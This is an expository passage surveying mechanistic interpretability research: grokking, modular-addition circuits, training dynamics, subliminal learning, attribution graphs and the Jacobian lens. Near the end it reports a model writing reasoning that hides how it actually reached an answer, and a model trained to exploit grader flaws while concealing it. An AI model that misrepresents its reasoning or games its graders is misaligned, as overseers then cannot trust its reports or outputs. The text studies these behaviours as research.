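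*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network as moving from rote memorisation to principled understanding. Whether or not this is right, Nanda and colleagues' own understanding of the network still had gaps. They could not predict when the jump would come, their analysis took a great deal of manual work, and their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

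Grokking is also less general than it first seemed. Nanda and colleagues found no gap between training and test performance when the networks had enough data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, by changing the size of the starting weights. In 2023 Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that they used this account to predict a reverse effect, "ungrokking", and then observed it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) still called it an open problem to explain the training dynamics of modular addition as well as researchers could explain the finished algorithms. As of 2026, progress measures work most completely on grokking.

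### Two ways to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can learn another method for the same task. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied the attention mechanism, which sets how much each input position contributes to the calculation. A standard network learned the method described above, which they call the Clock, while a network with attention fixed at a constant value learned a different one, the Pizza.

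The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 9 and 5 on a clock face, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, halfway to the edge. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is 60° again, or 2 o'clock. This avoids multiplying the two inputs together, but it has a weakness. The score for each answer is now

$$\left|\cos\frac{A-B}{2}\right| \cos(A+B-C)$$

and the first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 9 and 5 it is 0.5. For 10 and 4, which lie opposite each other, it is 0, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true for 11 and 5. So with a single circle the network can't tell a sum of 2 from a sum of 4. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but the near misses cause trouble, and the Pizza network makes up for it by using several circles. With only one of them it got 32.8% of the sums right.

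Both networks reached perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by checking whether confidence in the right answer depended on the distance between the inputs, and whether small changes to the two inputs had the same effect. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two designs in different proportions. Networks with more real attention tended to learn the Clock and those with less the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. Most networks learned neither. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and 6–12% of the deeper ones did. They left the other networks' methods for future work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition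 in Neural Networks* (2025) has since argued that one abstract algorithm covers the task.

Even for addition, a network's data and scores were not enough to infer its method. Zhong and colleagues identified the two methods from finished networks, without help from training records. By training many networks, they learned which settings lead to which method, and this helps explain why a given network uses the method it does.

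Besides its three main circles, the Pizza network contains three more that cover exactly the pairs the main ones handle badly. These extra circles are visible in the weights but contribute little to the final answer. On their own they get 16.7% of the sums right, and without them the network still gets over 90%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training, when the main ones were still weak, and that weight decay later made them nearly irrelevant. Confirming this would require checkpoints from the training run.

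### Leftovers and side effects

Naomi Saphra, in *Interpretability Creationism*, argues that parts like these are a general problem for anyone who studies only finished networks. Until the theory of evolution showed that cuckoos fool other birds into raising their chicks, Europeans long believed that the host bird felt honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest and fed the chick out of hospitality. Saphra thinks researchers who find a readable pattern in a network can just as easily make up a pleasing story about its purpose.

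A pattern found in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that was never useful. It may also have mattered only because something else later developed from it. Saphra argues that removing the pattern to see what breaks is an unreliable test, because the change can put the network in conditions that never arose in training, where it may fail for unrelated reasons. Saphra therefore recommends that researchers who analyse the last checkpoint make a habit of running the same analysis on several earlier ones, which takes little extra work, to check whether their explanation still makes sense.

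The cuckoo is a slightly odd example, because a birdwatcher who noticed that the host's own chicks had disappeared could have doubted the hospitality story without any theory of evolution. Saphra's research gives a better one. When Saphra and co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers repeatedly from different random seeds, the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. Training might have been getting stuck in one of several places, or some runs might have been slower and would have moved to the better cluster later. The finished classifiers fit both explanations, but the checkpoints showed runs settling more firmly into their own cluster as training went on, which supports the first.

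Saphra also concedes that some claims need no history, just as people knew long before Darwin that eyes see, and that observing training cannot replace experiments for causal claims. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), Saphra went further, saying that without understanding a model's origins, "you don't understand why anything works". The essay mainly supports the weaker claim that history is evidence about the present state. The extra circles in the Pizza network, for example, would be just as idle in a copy that arose by chance.

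### Interfering with grammar during training

Saphra also co-wrote *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which reports a causal experiment on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Researchers already knew that some of BERT's attention heads (the separate units of its attention mechanism) specialise in grammar. In "the dog buried an old bone", one head might link "bone" to "old" and another to "buried". It was less clear whether the model needs these heads to handle grammar. Chen and colleagues found that, across finished models trained from different random seeds, more of this specialisation was not associated with better performance.

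They first watched the structure develop. In all three runs it appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Shortly afterwards the models began to do better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to an acceptable sentence than to an unacceptable one paired with it.

One thing happening before another does not show that it is the cause, so Chen and colleagues trained more models with an extra term in the loss:

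$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for filling in hidden words. $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on the word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically related words, and a negative one rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of general language tasks.

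| Grammatical attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising the structure throughout training lowered the grammar score, and neither the structure nor the jump in grammatical ability clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs the structure to learn the harder parts of grammar. Rewarding the structure throughout training did not improve grammar and made the model considerably worse at everything else, so strengthening a structure that people can read does not necessarily help a model.

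The last row suggests that the grammatical structure competes with another strategy. In the models with the penalty, the loss fell early, at about 6,000 steps, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of a strategy that the grammatical one normally crowds out. A brief penalty gives that strategy a start and lets the grammatical structure appear afterwards, sooner than usual. If the penalty lasts too long, the structure never makes its usual jump. The worst time to lift the penalty is during the switch to the other strategy. Someone with only the finished models could not have learned any of this.

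The argument for necessity is strong but not conclusive. The penalty discourages attention to grammatically related words for any purpose, and these are often the most informative words in the sentence. The loss also rose from 1.77 to 2.02, so some of the fall in the grammar score may reflect a generally weaker model. The penalised model still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.5, so it had kept a fair amount of grammar. Chen and colleagues say that the model finds other ways to represent some of it. They ran three seeds per setting, and the benefit of a brief penalty was no longer statistically significant in longer runs.

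This experiment also required training the model again, because a log of the ordinary run would have recorded the order of events but not what happens if the structure is missing. Retraining is realistic for BERT but not for outsiders studying a leading commercial model.

### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Chen and colleagues knew which structure they were looking for, whereas *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks features that nobody specified in advance, in a Pythia language model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature may involve different units at different checkpoints, so comparing the same unit across checkpoints might be meaningless. The study therefore uses a crosscoder, an additional network that learns a single list of features from the activations of two or three checkpoints and is trained to reconstruct each checkpoint's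 activations from that list. Some of these features belong to one checkpoint and others to several.

The early features with the most influence on grammatical tasks tended to respond to particular tokens, while later ones responded to whole groups, such as nouns made from verbs ("arrival", "refusal"). By 286 billion tokens, influence had shifted from low-level and uninterpretable features to grammatical ones. The features kept changing in this way even after accuracy had levelled off, so someone looking only at test scores would have missed these later changes.

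From the last checkpoint alone, a researcher could probably have found the grammatical features, but not what came before them. The early features mostly faded, so Saphra's worry about leftovers is less pressing than it would be if those features had remained prominent in the finished model without doing anything.

The method has weaknesses that the study of modular addition did not have. When the model ran on reconstructed activations, its loss usually rose by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 for checkpoints far apart in training. People also name a feature from the texts that activate it most, and those texts may not reflect everything it does. With so much training between the three checkpoints, nobody can tell whether a group detector grew out of several token detectors or replaced them.

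### Two networks that draw the same skull

The studies of addition compared networks that had learned by the same general procedure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two very different procedures. One was used on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the software mutated the small networks that had produced them. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. After many generations, one visitor's network produced a picture of a skull.

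Kumar and colleagues gave a layered version of the same architecture random weights and trained it with gradient descent to draw the same picture. Its output looks identical, but the two networks are very different inside. Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so it too can be viewed as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the shape of the head, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units look like a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

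The difference also affects what changing a single weight does. Changing some weights in the evolved network opens the mouth or closes one eye, while changing any weight in the trained network distorts the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation unified and factored, and the second fractured and entangled.

The exclusive-or network from the first section has a simple counterpart that shows the idea. In the original, both (0,1) and (1,0) reach the output through $h_1$. A second network can treat them separately:

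$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2, \qquad v = (1, 1)$$

| Input | Original | Original with $v_1 = 1.5$ | Second network | Second network with $v_1 = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Exclusive-or does not depend on the order of its inputs. After the change, the second network is wrong in only one place, but its output now depends on the order. The original network's output still does not, even though it is wrong in three places. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which discusses the skulls, makes the general point that two representations can match in everything we observe and still differ when someone intervenes.

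The example also shows that a fractured network isn't necessarily opaque. Anyone can read the second one, and it's arguably easier to follow than the first. Fracture makes a large network hard to understand when the network handles the same regularity in hundreds of places and a person has to find them all.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference between the skulls mainly to the order of learning. Among the evolved skull's ancestors, symmetry came first, then something like a face, and only then a skull, so the skull could inherit the symmetry. Gradient descent fitted the other network directly to the finished picture, so that network didn't need to learn symmetry separately. The researchers suggest that language models may have a similar problem because they learn calculus at the same time as the arithmetic it should build on.

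The final weights are enough to show that the two networks differ, but the family tree helps explain why. That explanation is plausible but hard to isolate, because the evolved network differed in several other ways. It started small and grew, its architecture developed together with its weights, and people picked the images they liked. Kumar and colleagues cite a useful comparison from 2011, in which researchers ran the same evolutionary software with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target and got much larger, more bloated networks. This suggests that aiming directly at a target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

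Kumar and colleagues' argument is much weaker when extended to language models. They examined a skull and two other pictures in depth, but their evidence about large models is mostly about behaviour. For example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, but as they admit, it may have had either one general method for adding or just more special cases. Inconsistent answers are a reason to look inside a model, but they are weak evidence about what is inside.

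### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that seemed to make a model's ancestry matter more directly. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out anything that isn't a number and train a second model, the student, on the rest, without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before this training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

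They also found that it failed between models that started from different random weights, and they offered a mathematical reason. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved.

The two exclusive-or networks illustrate this. Suppose the teacher and student both start as the original network, with $v = (1, -1.5)$. The teacher takes the training step on (1,1) from the first section, which changes its weights to (0.9, −1.55). The student trains only on the teacher's output for (1,0), which is now 0.9. This lowers the student's $v_1$ to 0.9, and its output for (1,1) falls from 0.5 to 0.3, although it has never trained on that input. If the student is the second network instead, the same training changes its $v_1$ to 0.9 but leaves its output for (1,1)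 at 0. Training on (1,0) changes the student's output for (1,1) only if the two inputs share a hidden unit in the student, as they do in the teacher.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues later found that most of the transfer in subliminal learning depends on a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would have continued differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. It suggests that the teacher acts almost like a random network when it writes the numbers, so only a very similar network can learn anything from them. This would explain both the effect of shuffling and the need for a shared starting point.

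Nief and colleagues then found that the effect is fragile. Cloud and colleagues had fine-tuned their open models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how complex it can be. In one set of runs about wolves, the model mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it did so in 1% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

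The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The 50.4% figure is for students trained and tested with the same prompt, and it fell to 12.9% when the test had no prompt. Nief and colleagues located most of the effect in the calculations at the word "Qwen" in that prompt.

By mid-2026 it looked as if the effect needed a shared starting point and perhaps LoRA too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) disputes both. It varies one ingredient of pretraining at a time and reports that teacher and student need not share starting weights, data order, data, size or architecture. It also reports that the effect does not require LoRA. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, because in one of the paper's two settings the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token, which contain much more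 information than a list of numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) probably gives the fairest short summary, which is that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but can cross between different models if the data cover a broad range of subjects.

It's also unclear what passes from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most experiments use teachers with a preference for a particular animal, so the results don't show whether the student acquires that preference or only a tendency to bring up the animal more often.

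Shared ancestry is therefore a risk factor, not a requirement, but the experiments still help show which records are worth keeping. A person could read all of the student's training data, which is a list of numbers, without suspecting anything. A record of which model wrote the numbers, and under what instructions, would be more useful. Even testing the finished student reveals little to someone who doesn't know how it was trained. Without the system prompt used in training, the student mentions wolves only 4 percentage points more often than the original model. A tester who knows that prompt can use it and see the effect at once.

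## Following a single decision as it is computed, 2025 and 2026

A person who gets a strange answer from a language model usually wants to know how the model produced it. The weights alone are not enough to explain this, because the same weights have different effects on different inputs. In the exclusive-or network, for example, $v_2$ affects the output only when the input is (1,1).

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem on a much larger scale in *Circuit Tracing*, which studied an 18-layer language model. They calculated fixed connection strengths between the model's features, which are recurring patterns of activation that people can often name. One feature made the name of a game more likely, but many of its strongest connections led to features with no obvious relation to games. Because all features write to and read from the same long list of numbers, two features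 can have a strong connection even if they are never active together in ordinary text, in which case the connection has no effect. Many more of the connections made sense after they were weighted by how strongly both features were active together, which researchers can measure only by running the model.

### Layers, then tokens

A language model keeps one long list of numbers for each token of its text. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than the token's identity. Each later layer reads the list and adds to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The other layers, which work much like the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network, process each token's list separately. After the last layer, a fixed set of weights turns the final token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

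Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, followed this sequence in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They gave the model the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and listed the words that the activations at each layer tend to make it write. None of the relevant numbers appeared in the first third of the network. About 70% of the way through, 21 topped the list, followed a little later by 42. The answer, 49, topped the list only in the final layers, and it was the only one of these numbers that the model wrote.

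The model then picks a token using the scores, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. The weights stay the same, but the model's own output is now part of its input. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 of these passes. Information can reach a later pass through the tokens, which anyone can read, or through the activations at earlier positions, which attention layers can use but which do not appear in the text.

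### How researchers build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues developed a way to trace a single pass. They could not simply follow individual units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Instead, they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the layers between the attention layers using features. With $y^{\ell}$ for the output of the original layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{\ell}$ for the imitation, training minimises

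$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \text{a penalty for active features}$$

The penalty matters because a person can only study a calculation in which few features are active. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, and about 235 are active at each token.

For a particular prompt, they replace the original layers with the features and add a correction wherever the imitation is off. They also hold the attention patterns at the values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum:

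$$\text{input to } t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt. An attribution graph is a diagram with the features as points and these contributions as arrows. For the exclusive-or network on (1,1), the arrow from $h_1$ to the output has a value of 2 × 1 = 2 and the arrow from $h_2$ has 1 × (−2) = −2, so the output is 0. On (1,0), the arrow from $h_1$ has a value of 1 and there is no arrow from $h_2$.

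Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. With the usual settings, this leaves about a tenth of the points and loses around 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so researchers group related points by hand until the diagram is small enough to read. A complete log of the run would already give what Creel calls run transparency, but nobody could follow it, so researchers use the graph to try to make the run readable.

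### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was the sum 36 + 59, which the model gets right. The trace shows two parallel paths, and neither matches the explanation the model gave when asked how it got the answer.

| | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traced path for the rough size | Add something near 36 to something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
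| Traced path for the last digit | Add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| The model's own account | 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | 95 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Put this way, the method works whenever the rough estimate is off by less than 5, and it needs no carrying.

The step that combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" looks like a detour, but Ameisen and colleagues show that something like it is necessary. Suppose that a feature tried to detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input would be one part for the first number plus one part for the second, so that

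$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. This means the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model avoids this problem by memorising the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

The model's account describes the method that schools teach. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced 95 in the conversation where it gave this account, and found the same features as when it was given only the sum. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process, which produced these paths. The account is a good justification of the answer, since carrying the 1 does give 95, but it doesn't describe how the model computed it.

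### Changing features to test the trace

Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis about the original model, because the graph describes the imitation. They test it by strengthening or suppressing features in the original and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The rough path still put the sum in the nineties, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The evidence that the two paths are largely separate is more convincing. Suppressing the rough features on the input numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last digit, and suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate mostly unchanged.

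The "6 and 9" feature was also active in some unexpected places, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. They had found the feature on a different prompt, 36 + 59, so this result is better evidence for its label than another test on that prompt would have been.

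To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. In a rhyming poem, features for the rhyme word "rabbit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Changing them there changed how the line ended, but the same change at other tokens had no effect. So activations that a reader of the poem cannot see partly determined the last word several passes before the model produced it. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

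These examples are cases where the method worked. They estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and say that even then it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The tests are also coarse, because they usually change several features at once, at whichever layer has the largest effect, and check only whether the results go in the expected direction. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they disturbed the imitation and the original in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

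### What the replacement model leaves out

The corrections make the replacement model's output exactly match the original's on the prompt under study, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute it in the same way. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which influence other points but are themselves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues studied the model's refusal of a request, written in garbled capitals, for malicious software. Nearly all the points on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source.

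Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to some tokens rather than others. If a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answered B because a feature was active on option B. The graph is nearly useless for a question like this because it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, which happened in the attention layers.

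Graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can be just as important. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents a fact, the explanation may depend on why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues can add inactive features to a graph, but only if they already suspect which of the millions to add.

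Finally, the imitation may use fewer steps than the original model. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a transcoder that works one layer at a time shows a chain of seven steps made up of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is much easier to read, but it is less accurate if the original model really does go through those steps.

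### Words on the way to an answer

The lists of words that Gurnee and colleagues used for the sum come from a newer technique called the Jacobian lens, which does not need a replacement model. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, for the current token and all later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

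Here, $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Multiplying the activations by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's output weights gives a score for each word. The average shows what the activations would generally make the model say, whereas an attribution graph shows what a feature does on one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations the lens picks out "verbalizable".

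When a model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Replacing the "spider" component with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, this kind of replacement produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

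The model seems to use the intermediate idea, "spider", before it has the answer, 8. Replacing the "spider" component took effect earlier than replacing the answer itself, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the "spider" component already contained a trace of the number 8, both replacements should have worked at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the hidden steps without using the lens and split each into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but it had most of the influence on this kind of reasoning. Swapping only the verbalizable part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while swapping only the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from affecting the verbalizable part, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

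The model performs other tasks without using the verbalizable part. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said French when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a similar test, the model broke lines of text at the right width even though no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear there when the model was asked how long a line was, and changing them changed its answer.

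The lens can reveal a step that the model uses to answer a question but miss the process by which the model writes a grammatical sentence or breaks a line. Its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it works poorly for ideas that take more than one token to express. The step that mattered most in the addition case, "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", is such an idea, so the lens would probably miss it. This may be part of the reason the model left that step out when it explained its addition, but that is a guess.

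The phrase "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and the tracing results don't depend on the answer. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the comparison with the brain. They exchanged questions with the Anthropic team while it was revising the report, so their commentary is not an independent replication.

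### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many models write out steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. The model's account of how it added 36 and 59 came after the answer, so it could not have affected the result. But as a model writes a chain of thought, each part becomes input for what it computes next, so the answer can depend on it. The chain of thought is therefore part of the process, though it may still misstate how the model arrived at each step.

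Lindsey and colleagues traced a case of this in which the model had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and according to the graph, it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written steps led to the new answer instead.

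The cosine is about 0.755 (in radians), so a reader who checked the step would see 0.8 as a reasonable rounding and would not learn that the model had worked backwards. In a comparison prompt that needed the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 regardless of the answer the user suggested, and the trace showed that it had calculated the root.

They also traced a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that grade language models, and not to reveal this. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one of the same texts when the conversation format was removed. One flaw was that the grading systems gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to the flaws lowered the probability that the model would add such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

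These cases show that written reasoning can misrepresent the model's computation. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because in each case the researchers chose or built the prompt or model and already had a good idea of what to look for. Someone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought can check the written steps but may miss why the model wrote them.

### More than one explanation that fits

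The evidence for all of these conclusions is that an explanation fits what the model does and that the model responds as expected when someone intervenes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation can pass such tests. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or, using two hidden layers of three units each so that the network was small enough for a computer to search possible explanations systematically.

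They first looked for parts of the network that compute exclusive-or on their own, and found 85. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read the units in each part as a consistent set of logic gates, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting with a logical formula and searching for units that behave like its steps, even under intervention. They tried two formulas for this network, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

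The exclusive-or network from the first section also has two readings. On the counting reading, $h_1$ is the number of inputs that are 1, $h_2$ is the excess over 1, and the output is the count minus twice the excess. On the logical reading, $h_1$ means "at least one", $h_2$ means "both", and the output means "at least one but not both". A person can test these readings by copying the value of $h_1$ from a run on one input into a run on another.

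| Test | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Actual output | Counting reading | Logical reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run (1,0) with $h_1$ from (1,1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Run (1,1) with $h_1$ from (1,0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If every output above 0.5 counts as 1 and everything else as 0, both readings pass, here and for every other combination of hidden values. Only the exact outputs give a reason to prefer the counting reading to the logical one. The logical reading could be seen as a rougher version of the same explanation. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found are harder to reconcile this way, because they assign different gates to the same units or put the same gate in different places.

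Part of this result is less worrying than the totals make it seem. Each of the 85 parts could do the job alone, which shows that the network has spare capacity, but the intact network could still work in only one way. Spare capacity doesn't account for the many interpretations of a single part, or for the two formulas that both passed the intervention tests.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from parts of the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when the search started from formulas. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at that scale should show why.

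Ameisen and colleagues also discuss an earlier description of addition in language models. According to them, Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers and found evidence of the Clock method, which Nanda and colleagues had found in their small network. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features are essentially rougher and finer versions of that method. If so, the two descriptions are compatible, but it would be premature to call either *the* process by which the model adds.

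Méloux and colleagues see two ways to respond. People could settle for explanations that let them predict and control the network, in which case having several does no harm. Or they could demand stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify any omissions. In the researchers' experiments, preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out.

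Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more confident that each network contains a single underlying explanation of its behaviour. They consider an outside explanation faithful if its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at every layer. This standard favours the counting reading, because $h_1$ is 2 on (1,1). It seems right as a standard of accuracy, but the more closely an explanation has to match the activations, the more it resembles a complete log, which is unique but impossible for anyone to follow.

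### Steps that people can trace but not name

Even if there were only one correct trace, a person might not be able to say what its steps mean. *Position* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity in models that make predictions from measurements over time. A model is structurally opaque to people who do not understand how its calculation works. The paper uses Facchini and Termine's term, semantic opacity, for steps that people cannot express in terms that experts in the field use.

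Their example is an engineer whose model predicts from temperature readings that a machine is about to fail. The engineer thinks in terms of overheating, thermal stress and wear. If the model updates its internal values by a simple linear rule, $z_{t+1} = A z_t$, the engineer can follow every step and still be unable to connect any of the values with wear. A model might instead have one value for each of the engineer's concepts but relate them through a dense network, so that nobody can see how stress affected wear.

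In an attribution graph, the arrows address structural opacity and the labels address semantic opacity. Sometimes both work, and in one such case a doctor could follow the trace without knowing anything about neural networks. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant woman's symptoms and asked which other symptom to check for. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, but features for it were active and led to the answer, visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder whose features had also been active.

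The labels are often much less secure than this. Ameisen and colleagues first thought a feature for "6 and 9" represented sums that end in 5, because they had looked only at texts that activated it. They noticed the mistake because they could check the feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They expect labelling to be much harder for features that seem to represent a harmful request or an unfamiliar name, because nobody can list every possible input for those.

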